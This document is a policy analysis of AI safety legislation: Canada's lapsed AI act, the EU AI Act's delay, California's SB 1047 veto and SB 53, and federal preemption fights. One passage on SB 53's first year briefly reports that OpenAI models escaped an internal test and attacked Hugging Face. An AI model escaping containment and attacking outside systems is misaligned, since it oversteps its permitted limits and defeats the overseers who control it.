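Canada got further than Britain because Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced a bill, C-27, in June 2022. One part of it, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased results, monitor how well their measures worked, and tell the government if a system was likely to cause serious harm. The minister in charge could have ordered a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent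 harm. Fines for the worst offences would have reached 5 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

Two problems slowed the bill. Its AI part did not define "high-impact", leaving that to later regulations, so companies and civil society groups could not tell whom it would cover. In November 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the minister proposed a list of high-impact uses and new duties for general-purpose systems, so the committee studying the bill had to consider a substantially different text. The government had also combined the AI part with a long rewrite of Canadian privacy law. The committee began voting clause by clause in spring 2024, got stuck on the privacy part, which came first, and never reached the AI part.

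On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister, and at his request the Governor General prorogued Parliament until 24 March. Prorogation ends a session of Parliament without an election, and any government bill that has not passed dies with it. The House of Commons can vote to bring such a bill back at the same stage in the next session, but it had no chance to do so because Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, called an election on 23 March, before the House had met again. An election ends the Parliament, and after it a government has to start again with a new bill.

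The Liberals, who had written the act, won that election in April and could have reintroduced it. Carney appointed Canada's first minister for AI, the former journalist Evan Solomon, who said in June that the country would put less weight on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. Solomon did not intend to reintroduce the whole act. He wanted narrower rules, with privacy first, and the government had not introduced a replacement by the end of 2025.

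The bill containing Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act had been before Parliament for nearly 31 months when prorogation ended it. A government that still wanted the act could have reintroduced it in the summer of 2025 without the privacy clauses that had held up the bill. The prorogation let Carney's government drop the act by doing nothing, without having to vote it down or explain to supporters why it was withdrawing it.

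Some weaker measures survived. In September 2023 the government published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that make generative AI, as a stopgap until the act came into force, and companies could still follow it after the act died. The federal government also set up a public register of the AI systems it uses. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found this register offers "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can see which systems the government runs but the register gives them no way to challenge a decision.

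The Canadian AI Safety Institute also survived the change from Trudeau's government to Carney's, and it kept its name. Trudeau's government launched it in November 2024, eight weeks before the prorogation, with C$50 million over five years. It funds research through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research charity. In 2025 it joined UK AISI in funding work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Carney's government could keep the institute without controversy because its money came from the 2024 budget and did not depend on the act, and because its budget of C$10 million a year is less than a tenth of the British institute's.

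### How the European Union amended a law it had just passed

The EU passed its AI Act before the 2024 elections moved the European Parliament to the right. The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, three months before the elections, and it came into force that August. A new European Commission, the body that proposes and enforces EU law, took office in December, but its president was still Ursula von der Leyen, whose first Commission proposed the Act in 2021.

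The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It allows high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, if the provider manages risks, keeps records and provides for human oversight. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are stricter for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

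The first measure to be dropped was the AI Liability Directive, a companion to the Act that had not yet become law. The Commission had proposed it in September 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. In some cases it could also have presumed that the company's fault had caused the system's harmful output, a link that is otherwise very hard for an outsider to prove.

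In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Neither the Parliament nor the Council, in which member states' governments vote, had to approve. Axel Voss, the German conservative steering the proposal through the Parliament, objected strongly, but the Commission may normally withdraw its own proposal until the Council adopts a position on it. People harmed by AI can still use a revised directive on defective products, which covers software. That directive deals with death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it is little help to someone whom a hiring system has unfairly rejected.

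The Commission could not withdraw the AI Act in this way. It could only propose an amendment, which both the Parliament and the Council had to approve. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the "digital omnibus", a package that amends several laws at once. The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun to apply to companies on 2 August 2026 unless the amendment passed first. The negotiators finished in time, and the table shows what they changed.

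| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those developers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

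The legislators also used the occasion to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, after a scandal over chatbots that undressed people in photographs. Amending a law to weaken it also gives others a chance to strengthen it, which may be why some governments that dislike a law prefer to leave it alone.

### Competitiveness or elections

The elections do not explain the delay very well. In September 2023, nine months before Europeans voted, von der Leyen asked Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, to report on Europe's competitiveness. Draghi's report, published a year later, argued that Europe was falling behind the United States and China and named heavy regulation of technology as one of the causes. The new Commission made simplification a central aim. Much of this would probably have happened under any likely majority, because most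 of the large parties were worried about growth.

In 2025 the European Commission reversed its position on delaying parts of the AI Act without an EU election in between. In July, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-machine maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. A Commission spokesman refused and ruled out any pause or grace period. Four months later, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses by up to sixteen months. In the meantime, the French and German leaders had called for a delay, and the Trump administration had continued to attack European technology rules, though the Commission denied that these attacks influenced it.

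The Commission also had a technical reason to ask for a delay. A company that follows official European standards is presumed to comply with the high-risk rules, but the bodies writing those standards were more than a year late. Many member states had also failed to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without a delay, companies would have had to guess what compliance required, so even a Commission that cared only about safety might have asked for one, though it is hard to say how long it would have been.

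The 2024 elections affected the bargaining because they allowed the centre-right group in the Parliament to pass bills with the parties to its right. It did so in November 2025 to cut back rules on companies' environmental reporting, so the centre-left knew that refusing to negotiate on the AI Act might lead to a worse result. Most of the centre-left eventually voted for the delay, which suggests that few people in the Parliament thought the original dates could be kept.

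The duties on general-purpose models stayed in place, although some of the companies that wrote in July had wanted those paused too. The duties had applied since August 2025, and most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed a code of practice that explains how to meet them. Meta refused to sign. Most of the companies affected are American, so the duties put little burden on European industry, while the high-risk rules would have applied to thousands of European banks, manufacturers and employers. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the duties, also already existed.

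The delay to parts of the EU AI Act matters less for frontier safety than the headlines suggested, because the postponed rules mainly protect job applicants, borrowers and patients. The part that covers the most capable models has kept its original timetable.

### An expert body, a bill and a law

UK AISI and the Canadian institute were the easiest of these measures to abolish, yet both survived a change of government. Each costs little, threatens no company and gives ministers useful advice or standing abroad. The institutes last partly because they have no power over anyone, which also limits what they can do. They may even make a law seem less urgent to ministers. When people asked Narayan for legislation, he could point to a hundred specialists already testing models. Developers, who would have to obey a law, had a strong incentive to agree that the specialists were enough.

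No legislature voted down Labour's promised AI bill, Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act or the EU's AI Liability Directive, and no incoming party that had campaigned against them ended them. Labour dropped its own promise, Canada's Liberals did not revive their own bill, and von der Leyen's second Commission withdrew a proposal made by her first. Each measure was vulnerable until it was enacted, and over two or three years their sponsors changed their minds about what the economy could bear or the United States would accept.

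The AI Act forced its critics to work in public, meet a fixed date and persuade two institutions. They got a delay, though some had wanted much more. But the rules they postponed had not started, companies had not yet paid to comply with them, and no official was enforcing them. Developers of general-purpose models, by contrast, had already written their safety documents. A government that wants a law to last might therefore do better to give companies a short time to prepare. The missing standards show the risk in that, since a duty that begins before anyone knows how to meet it gives opponents a fair reason to ask for more time.

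## California's vetoed bill and the narrower law that followed

In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have been the first American law to regulate the developers of frontier AI models directly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom is a Democrat, his party held large majorities in both chambers, and no election took place between the vote and the veto. A year later he signed a narrower law by the same author. That law faces its first change of governor in January 2027.

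### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The California Legislature's final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's executive order, and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar figures, which would have risen only with inflation.

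The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if a person would have committed a crime by doing the same thing. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

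The vetoed bill would have required a developer to have a written safety plan before training began. The plan would have had to describe the tests for critical harm and the conditions for shutting the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer would also have had to publish the plan, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

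The bill would also have required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and every copy under the developer's control. This did not cover copies of the weights that the public had downloaded, which the developer could not recall.

Before releasing a model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not go ahead if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. This ban was the bill's strictest rule because it applied whatever the company had written in its own plan.

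From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Cloud companies would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut off that customer's access.

The attorney general could have sued over violations. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or put public safety in imminent danger, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation, and 30 percent for later violations. The maximum for a first violation would have been at least $10 million, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Courts could also have awarded damages. In judging whether a developer had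 taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its safety plan with those of other companies that made similarly powerful models, so the legal standard would have risen if the leading developers improved their plans.

A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the thresholds, the audit rules and the state's safety guidance. The governor would have appointed five members with the Senate's consent, and leaders of the legislature would have appointed the other four. Members would have served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, so a new governor could have dismissed a majority of the board on their first day in office.

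If Newsom had signed the bill, California's audit rules and guidance would also have had to be consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, a federal office that changed its name and mission in June 2025.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action had campaigned for it, as had the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, also supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

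OpenAI, Google, Meta and CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, opposed the bill. CalChamber argued that it would have stifled innovation. Eight of California's Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom that the risks were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. They included Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, who later pressed for more publication or more money at the federal testing centre. Both told the site in 2026 that they did not regret their opposition, and Khanna said he wanted federal regulation.

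In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power instead of the danger they posed. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, but agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He cited the national security guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was writing among the efforts already under way.

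Wiener replied that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, as TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports. Newsom had a point about small models. The state agency could have lowered the computing threshold, but the bill still would not have covered a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train. But that was a reason to widen the bill, and the law he signed a year later kept the same computing threshold. He was probably more concerned about the cost to an industry that he described at the start of his veto message as a source of state pride.

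### How a veto differs from repeal

Repealing a California law takes a majority in both chambers and the governor's signature, but the governor can veto a bill alone. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. SB 1047 had enough votes in the Senate, where two-thirds is 27 of 40, but was six short of the 54 it needed in the Assembly. The legislature had not overridden a governor since 1979, and it did not try to override this veto. FastDemocracy's online history of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, still ends with the entry "Consideration of Governor's veto pending".

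Repealing a law also takes something away from people who have come to use it. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, no auditor had a contract to lose and no developer had paid to comply, so the groups that Patashnik thinks protect a reform did not exist. But a veto doesn't discredit a policy the way a failed law can, and the bill's author can try again immediately. Wiener introduced his next bill, SB 53, on 7 January 2025, a hundred days after the veto.

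The veto mainly delayed California's AI policy. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have put state policy about two years ahead of where it was. That is a guess, and companies might have held up the bill in court, but its first audits would have been due in 2026.

### From the expert report to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of academics would help the state write better rules. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. According to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025), the group published a draft in March 2025 that asked legislators to consider requiring companies to disclose risks, bringing in independent evaluators, protecting whistleblowers and possibly setting up a system for reporting harmful models.

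The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out in June. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) explains its approach. It argues that governments know too little about AI risks to write detailed rules, but may suffer serious harm if they wait. The companies know more, so the state lets them design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies ways to check it. The account is sympathetic, since its writers include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the state's expert group.

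SB 53 at first dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. In July 2025 Wiener added duties for the largest developers, drawn from the expert report, and announced them in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The law did not require independent evaluators, which the draft had recommended, so the state has to take much more on trust than it can verify.

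Legislators then weakened the bill further to meet opponents' concerns. An analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the cuts:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models that they used only internally, and would send confidential summaries to the state instead.
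- Some kinds of safety incident counted only if they actually resulted in harm.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The weakening helped the bill pass. SB 53 received 59 votes in the Assembly, eleven more than SB 1047, and passed the Senate 29 to 8. It won more than two-thirds of the vote in both chambers, so the legislature could in theory have overridden a veto.

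Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, while OpenAI argued for national rules instead of state ones. The change of government in Washington may also have helped the bill become law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom stressed the lack of a federal framework in his signing statement. Any such effect is hard to separate from that of the cuts to the bill.

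### The two texts compared

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | More than 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the main duties | Every developer of a covered model | Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
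| Safety plan | Must meet a legal duty of reasonable care; published in edited form | The company writes, publishes and follows its own framework |
| Ban on releasing a model | Yes, if an unreasonable risk remains | No |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat |
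| Whistleblowers protected | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Mainly employees whose work concerns safety risks |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of training computing costs, then 30 percent, if harm or imminent danger results; also damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Duties on cloud companies | Customer checks and the ability to cut customers off | None |
| New oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | None |
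| Report with each new model | Statement to the attorney general | Public report, with a summary of risk assessments from the largest developers |

Suppose a company's tests show that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under SB 1047, the company could not have released the model until safeguards had reduced the risk to a reasonable level. Under SB 53, it can release the model if its own published framework allows that and it reports the assessment honestly. The attorney general can act if the company breaks the commitments in its framework, but not because those commitments are weak. A cautious company therefore has some reason to keep its framework vague.

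The fines are also much smaller. A fine of one million dollars is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to have the main duties. Advocates of a federal version thought SB 53 was too weak to copy. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough". Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection, which matters more in a law that depends on insiders.

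By contrast, *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, defends the law's limits but warns that the regular summaries of internal risks could become a formality. Companies have little reason to spend money fighting a law that costs them little, so some of the cuts that critics regret may help SB 53 last.

### The first year of SB 53

The law had been in force for about seven months when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report to the state. According to Mission Local, the law's reporting rules apply to a limited set of events outside evaluations, such as injury, death or dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model. The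 late amendment that restricted some categories to incidents with actual harm is probably part of the reason OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

Wiener thinks SB 1047 would have covered it. This is plausible because the bill counted a model acting without a user's request as one way an incident could happen. But the bill also required that an incident "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, and a company's lawyers could have argued about that for some time. The 72-hour deadline would at least have forced OpenAI to decide quickly. The bill's duties to secure a model and be able to shut it down also began before training, so they would have covered an escape during testing.

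Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. This is partly because the summaries of internal risks go to the state in confidence, and the law exempts them and the incident reports from public records requests. Legislators and journalists can read the published frameworks but have little to compare them with.

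Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the OpenAI incident. If OpenAI had no duty to report the incident, he may have to show that the company broke its own published framework or some other law. His office earlier announced plans to hire an AI expert and technical investigators, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since called for a stronger SB 53.

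Newsom also changed his position, ordering state agencies in September 2026 to draw up new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He also told agencies to speed up work on two new laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

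The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November and appear in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would restore much of what the veto had removed. The state would set minimum safety standards, companies would undergo independent testing throughout development, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The one addition to SB 1047 is a power to limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI without human input.

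The proposals would also cover companies that spend heavily on AI research but earn little, according to the auditing nonprofit AVERI. A start-up with a billion-dollar training budget and no sales is currently exempt from the main duties of SB 53, although SB 1047 would have covered it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the version it passed prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes instead of vetoing the bill, bringing it much closer to SB 53, and signed it that December. New York governors often bargain over bills in this way after they pass. New York thus avoided the year's delay that followed California's veto.

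New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set the same deadline, while the law that followed it allows 15 days.

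Illinois went further on audits. Its law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. It was the first state law to require them, as Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) after the governor signed it in July. An Illinois audit would probably examine the same staff, documents and models as a Californian one, so Californians may benefit even though their own law doesn't require audits.

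AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws together because they all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. This overlap makes each law harder to undo. If a later California legislature repealed SB 53, the largest developers would still have to publish frameworks for New York. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, suggested that matching laws in two large states could also be easier to defend against federal preemption, a greater danger to all three laws than repeal.

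### The first new governor

Newsom could not run for a third term. Xavier Becerra, also a Democrat, beat the Republican Steve Hilton in November 2026 and takes office in January 2027. Becerra was California's attorney general from 2017 to 2021 and sued the first Trump administration more than a hundred times. He then became Biden's health secretary.

His record on AI comes mostly from that second job. In December 2023 his department issued a rule that made developers of health record software disclose how predictive tools in their products work and how they had tested them. In 2024 it told hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to prevent discrimination by the algorithms they use in patient care. Both rules dealt with medical software, so it is hard to infer his views on frontier models from them, although the first, like SB 53, required disclosure.

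During the campaign, neither Becerra nor Hilton would commit to firm AI safety policies, including two requirements Newsom had just called for, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). But after winning, Becerra called the November recommendations a starting point in a statement reproduced in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). He said he would work with the legislature to put standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" into law.

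Becerra will have some reasons to move slowly. *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics* (Walters, 2026) describes state politicians who want to get tougher on AI while their budget relies on tax revenue from AI stocks. Newsom faced much the same conflict in 2024, when the legislature sent him a bill with most of what Becerra now says he wants, and he vetoed it a month later.

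A governor has limited power over SB 53 itself. Becerra can revoke Newsom's executive orders, including the one that produced the recommendations, and he will control the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. A governor who disliked the law could leave those reports unread. But only the attorney general can seek penalties, and voters elect the attorney general separately, so the governor cannot order the attorney general to drop a case.

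The recommendations lack this protection because they bind nobody until the legislature acts. AVERI urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers before he left office. If Becerra signs a bill in 2027, it will normally take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 1047's first audits would have begun.

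## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

After January 2025, state statutes became the main source of binding AI safety rules in the United States. The federal reporting duty on developers had ended when Biden's executive order was revoked, and federal testing was voluntary. The main state laws on frontier models are California's SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois.

No president can revoke state AI laws, but federal law can preempt them because the US Constitution puts it above state law. Congress can expressly bar states from regulating a subject. A court can also find that a state law conflicts with a federal one, or that Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that states cannot add their own rules. Opponents who cannot get SB 53 repealed in California can therefore seek a federal statute, which could override every state AI law at once.

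Most state AI laws would place little burden on developers. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) counts 136 state AI laws enacted in 2025, up from 99 the year before. Only 26 of the 136 imposed duties on companies that build or use AI, and most of those were narrow, such as rules on chatbots that pose as doctors. SB 53 was the most prominent exception.

### The ten-year moratorium

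In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause forbidding states to enforce most laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years. California could still have passed SB 53, but nobody could have enforced it until 2035. The clause included no federal rules to replace the state ones. It would have lasted through two presidential elections, and lifting it early would have required the usual 60 votes in the Senate.

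Republicans put the ban in the budget bill because the bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal broadband grants to meet the rule that such bills deal only with money. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans thought their own states had valuable AI laws and also objected to putting popular internet grants at risk.

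Seventeen Republican governors and 260 state legislators from all 50 states asked Congress to drop the clause. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, feared for her state's ELVIS Act, which protects people against AI copies of their voices. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that she agreed with Cruz on a shorter, five-year version, then backed out and joined Senate Democrats in an amendment to remove the clause.

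The Senate passed the amendment removing the ban by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of the ban voted to remove it once their deal had collapsed. They would probably have lost a close vote too, since all 47 Democrats opposed the ban and only four Republicans were needed to remove it. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the budget bill itself passed the Senate only 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. Republican leaders therefore had little room to fight over a side issue.

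### The defence bill

In November 2025, House Republican leaders, with Trump's support, planned to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence policy bill. They had not published any text when Republican governors began to object. Ron DeSantis of Florida called the idea a "subsidy to Big Tech", and the governors of Utah and Arkansas also criticised it. Congressional leaders left the ban out of the final bill in December.

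A defence bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so this version had to win over Democrats as well as the Republicans who had rejected the first. MultiState expected the new text to be narrower, focusing on laws from Democratic states, such as SB 53, to gain support in Republican ones. A narrower ban could still have blocked state laws on catastrophic risk, because the laws that Republican governors most wanted to keep dealt with matters such as deepfakes.

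### What a president can do without Congress

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, a few days after the attempt to override state AI laws through the defence bill failed. Federal statutes and treaties override state law, and so can regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress has given them. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal officials, so it cannot by itself override a state statute. Congress has passed no law that would let a president forbid states to regulate AI.

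People on both sides of the policy dispute accept this. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made the point within days of the signing. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom who thinks AI policy belongs at the federal level, wrote in a June 2026 commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF) that only Congress has the authority for broad preemption.

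The order therefore gave federal officials indirect ways to try to override state AI laws. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) sets the deadlines below.

| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Began on 9 January |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March | Not out by late June |
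| Commerce notice barring listed states from some broadband money | 11 March | Not out by late June |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on which state laws federal consumer law overrides | 11 March | Draft for comment on 1 July |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | Still waiting for the list in late June |
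| Proposal for a statute | None | White House framework on 20 March |

The Commerce Department's failure to publish its list of onerous state AI laws delayed much of the rest of the federal effort. The broadband penalty applies to states on the list, and the FCC's deadline runs from the list's publication. The department did not explain the delay, but the list would have been awkward to write, because an even-handed one might have had to include laws that Republican governors had defended a few months earlier.

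MultiState reported that an early draft of the order singled out SB 53 and dismissed its concern with catastrophic risk as "purely speculative". The final text names only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. But SB 53 could still be targeted, because the order tells the Commerce Department to look for laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and SB 53 consists largely of disclosure requirements.

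Under the order's reasoning, the federal ban on deceiving consumers should override a state law that makes a model alter its truthful answers, because such a law would require deception. The FTC's theory is a poor fit for laws that make developers publish their safety frameworks, since those laws do not change a model's answers. The commission voted 2 to 0 in July to seek comments on its draft policy statement, under which federal law would displace a law like Colorado's "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had replaced that law seven weeks before the vote. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, and a policy statement does not bind a court in any case.

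The FCC might in principle do more, because a valid federal regulation can override state law. It would first have to show that Congress gave it power over AI models. Its main statute covers communication by wire and radio, so a court might well decide that it lacks that power.

### Broadband money as leverage

The order threatened funding from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), through which the federal government pays to extend fast internet to places without it. The programme had about $21 billion left over after the Trump administration cut its construction costs, and states hoped to spend this on other purposes, such as training. The order required the Commerce Department to deny the leftover money to states with onerous AI laws, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants. A state that already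 had such a law could qualify by promising not to enforce it while the grant lasted.

A condition like this does not override state law, since a state can refuse the money. There are also limits on the conditions an agency can add, because the Supreme Court has held that Congress must state the conditions on federal grants clearly and that they must relate to the purpose of the money. The connection between a developer's safety plan and laying cable in rural areas seems weak, although the order's justification is that a patchwork of AI laws would hold back AI applications that need fast networks.

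The money remained on hold for much of 2026. In June, the official in charge told Congress that guidance would come that summer (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In September, the department directed some of the money to a new round of construction, then said that more guidance on the rest would not come soon (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026).

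California's dispute over a different part of the programme suggests how such a condition could work. The state had until 1 November to accept $1.42 billion on terms that would stop it enforcing its own internet regulations for 14 years, according to Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*. California took the money and sent the Commerce Department a letter saying that the terms were vague and did not override state law. The administration gave the letter little weight, according to Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*. The dispute was about internet service, but a similar clause on AI laws could bind a state long after the president who imposed it leaves office.

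### The lawsuits in Colorado and Minnesota

The Justice Department has backed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against two states. Colorado's 2024 act required companies to disclose information about AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending, and to prevent the systems from discriminating. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the department moved to join the case on 24 April. It was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

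The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It said the act pushed companies to treat people differently by race and sex to avoid unequal results, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked it. Jung counts this as the task force's first win. But the state had stopped defending the act's start date, and the legislature replaced the act before any court ruled on whether it was constitutional.

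Even the task force's role is uncertain. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* points out that the department's announcement did not mention it and that the complaint did not argue that Colorado was interfering with interstate commerce. That was the first argument the order suggested, but it has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farmers in other states.

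Minnesota won an early ruling in a lawsuit over its ban on AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. The law sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, and argued that it restricted free speech. The judge refused an emergency order on 31 July. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department then filed in support of the company.

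On 4 September the judge also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the case. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue. The judge found no irreparable harm and thought the public interest strongly favoured the state, but did not consider whether the law was constitutional. xAI appealed the same day.

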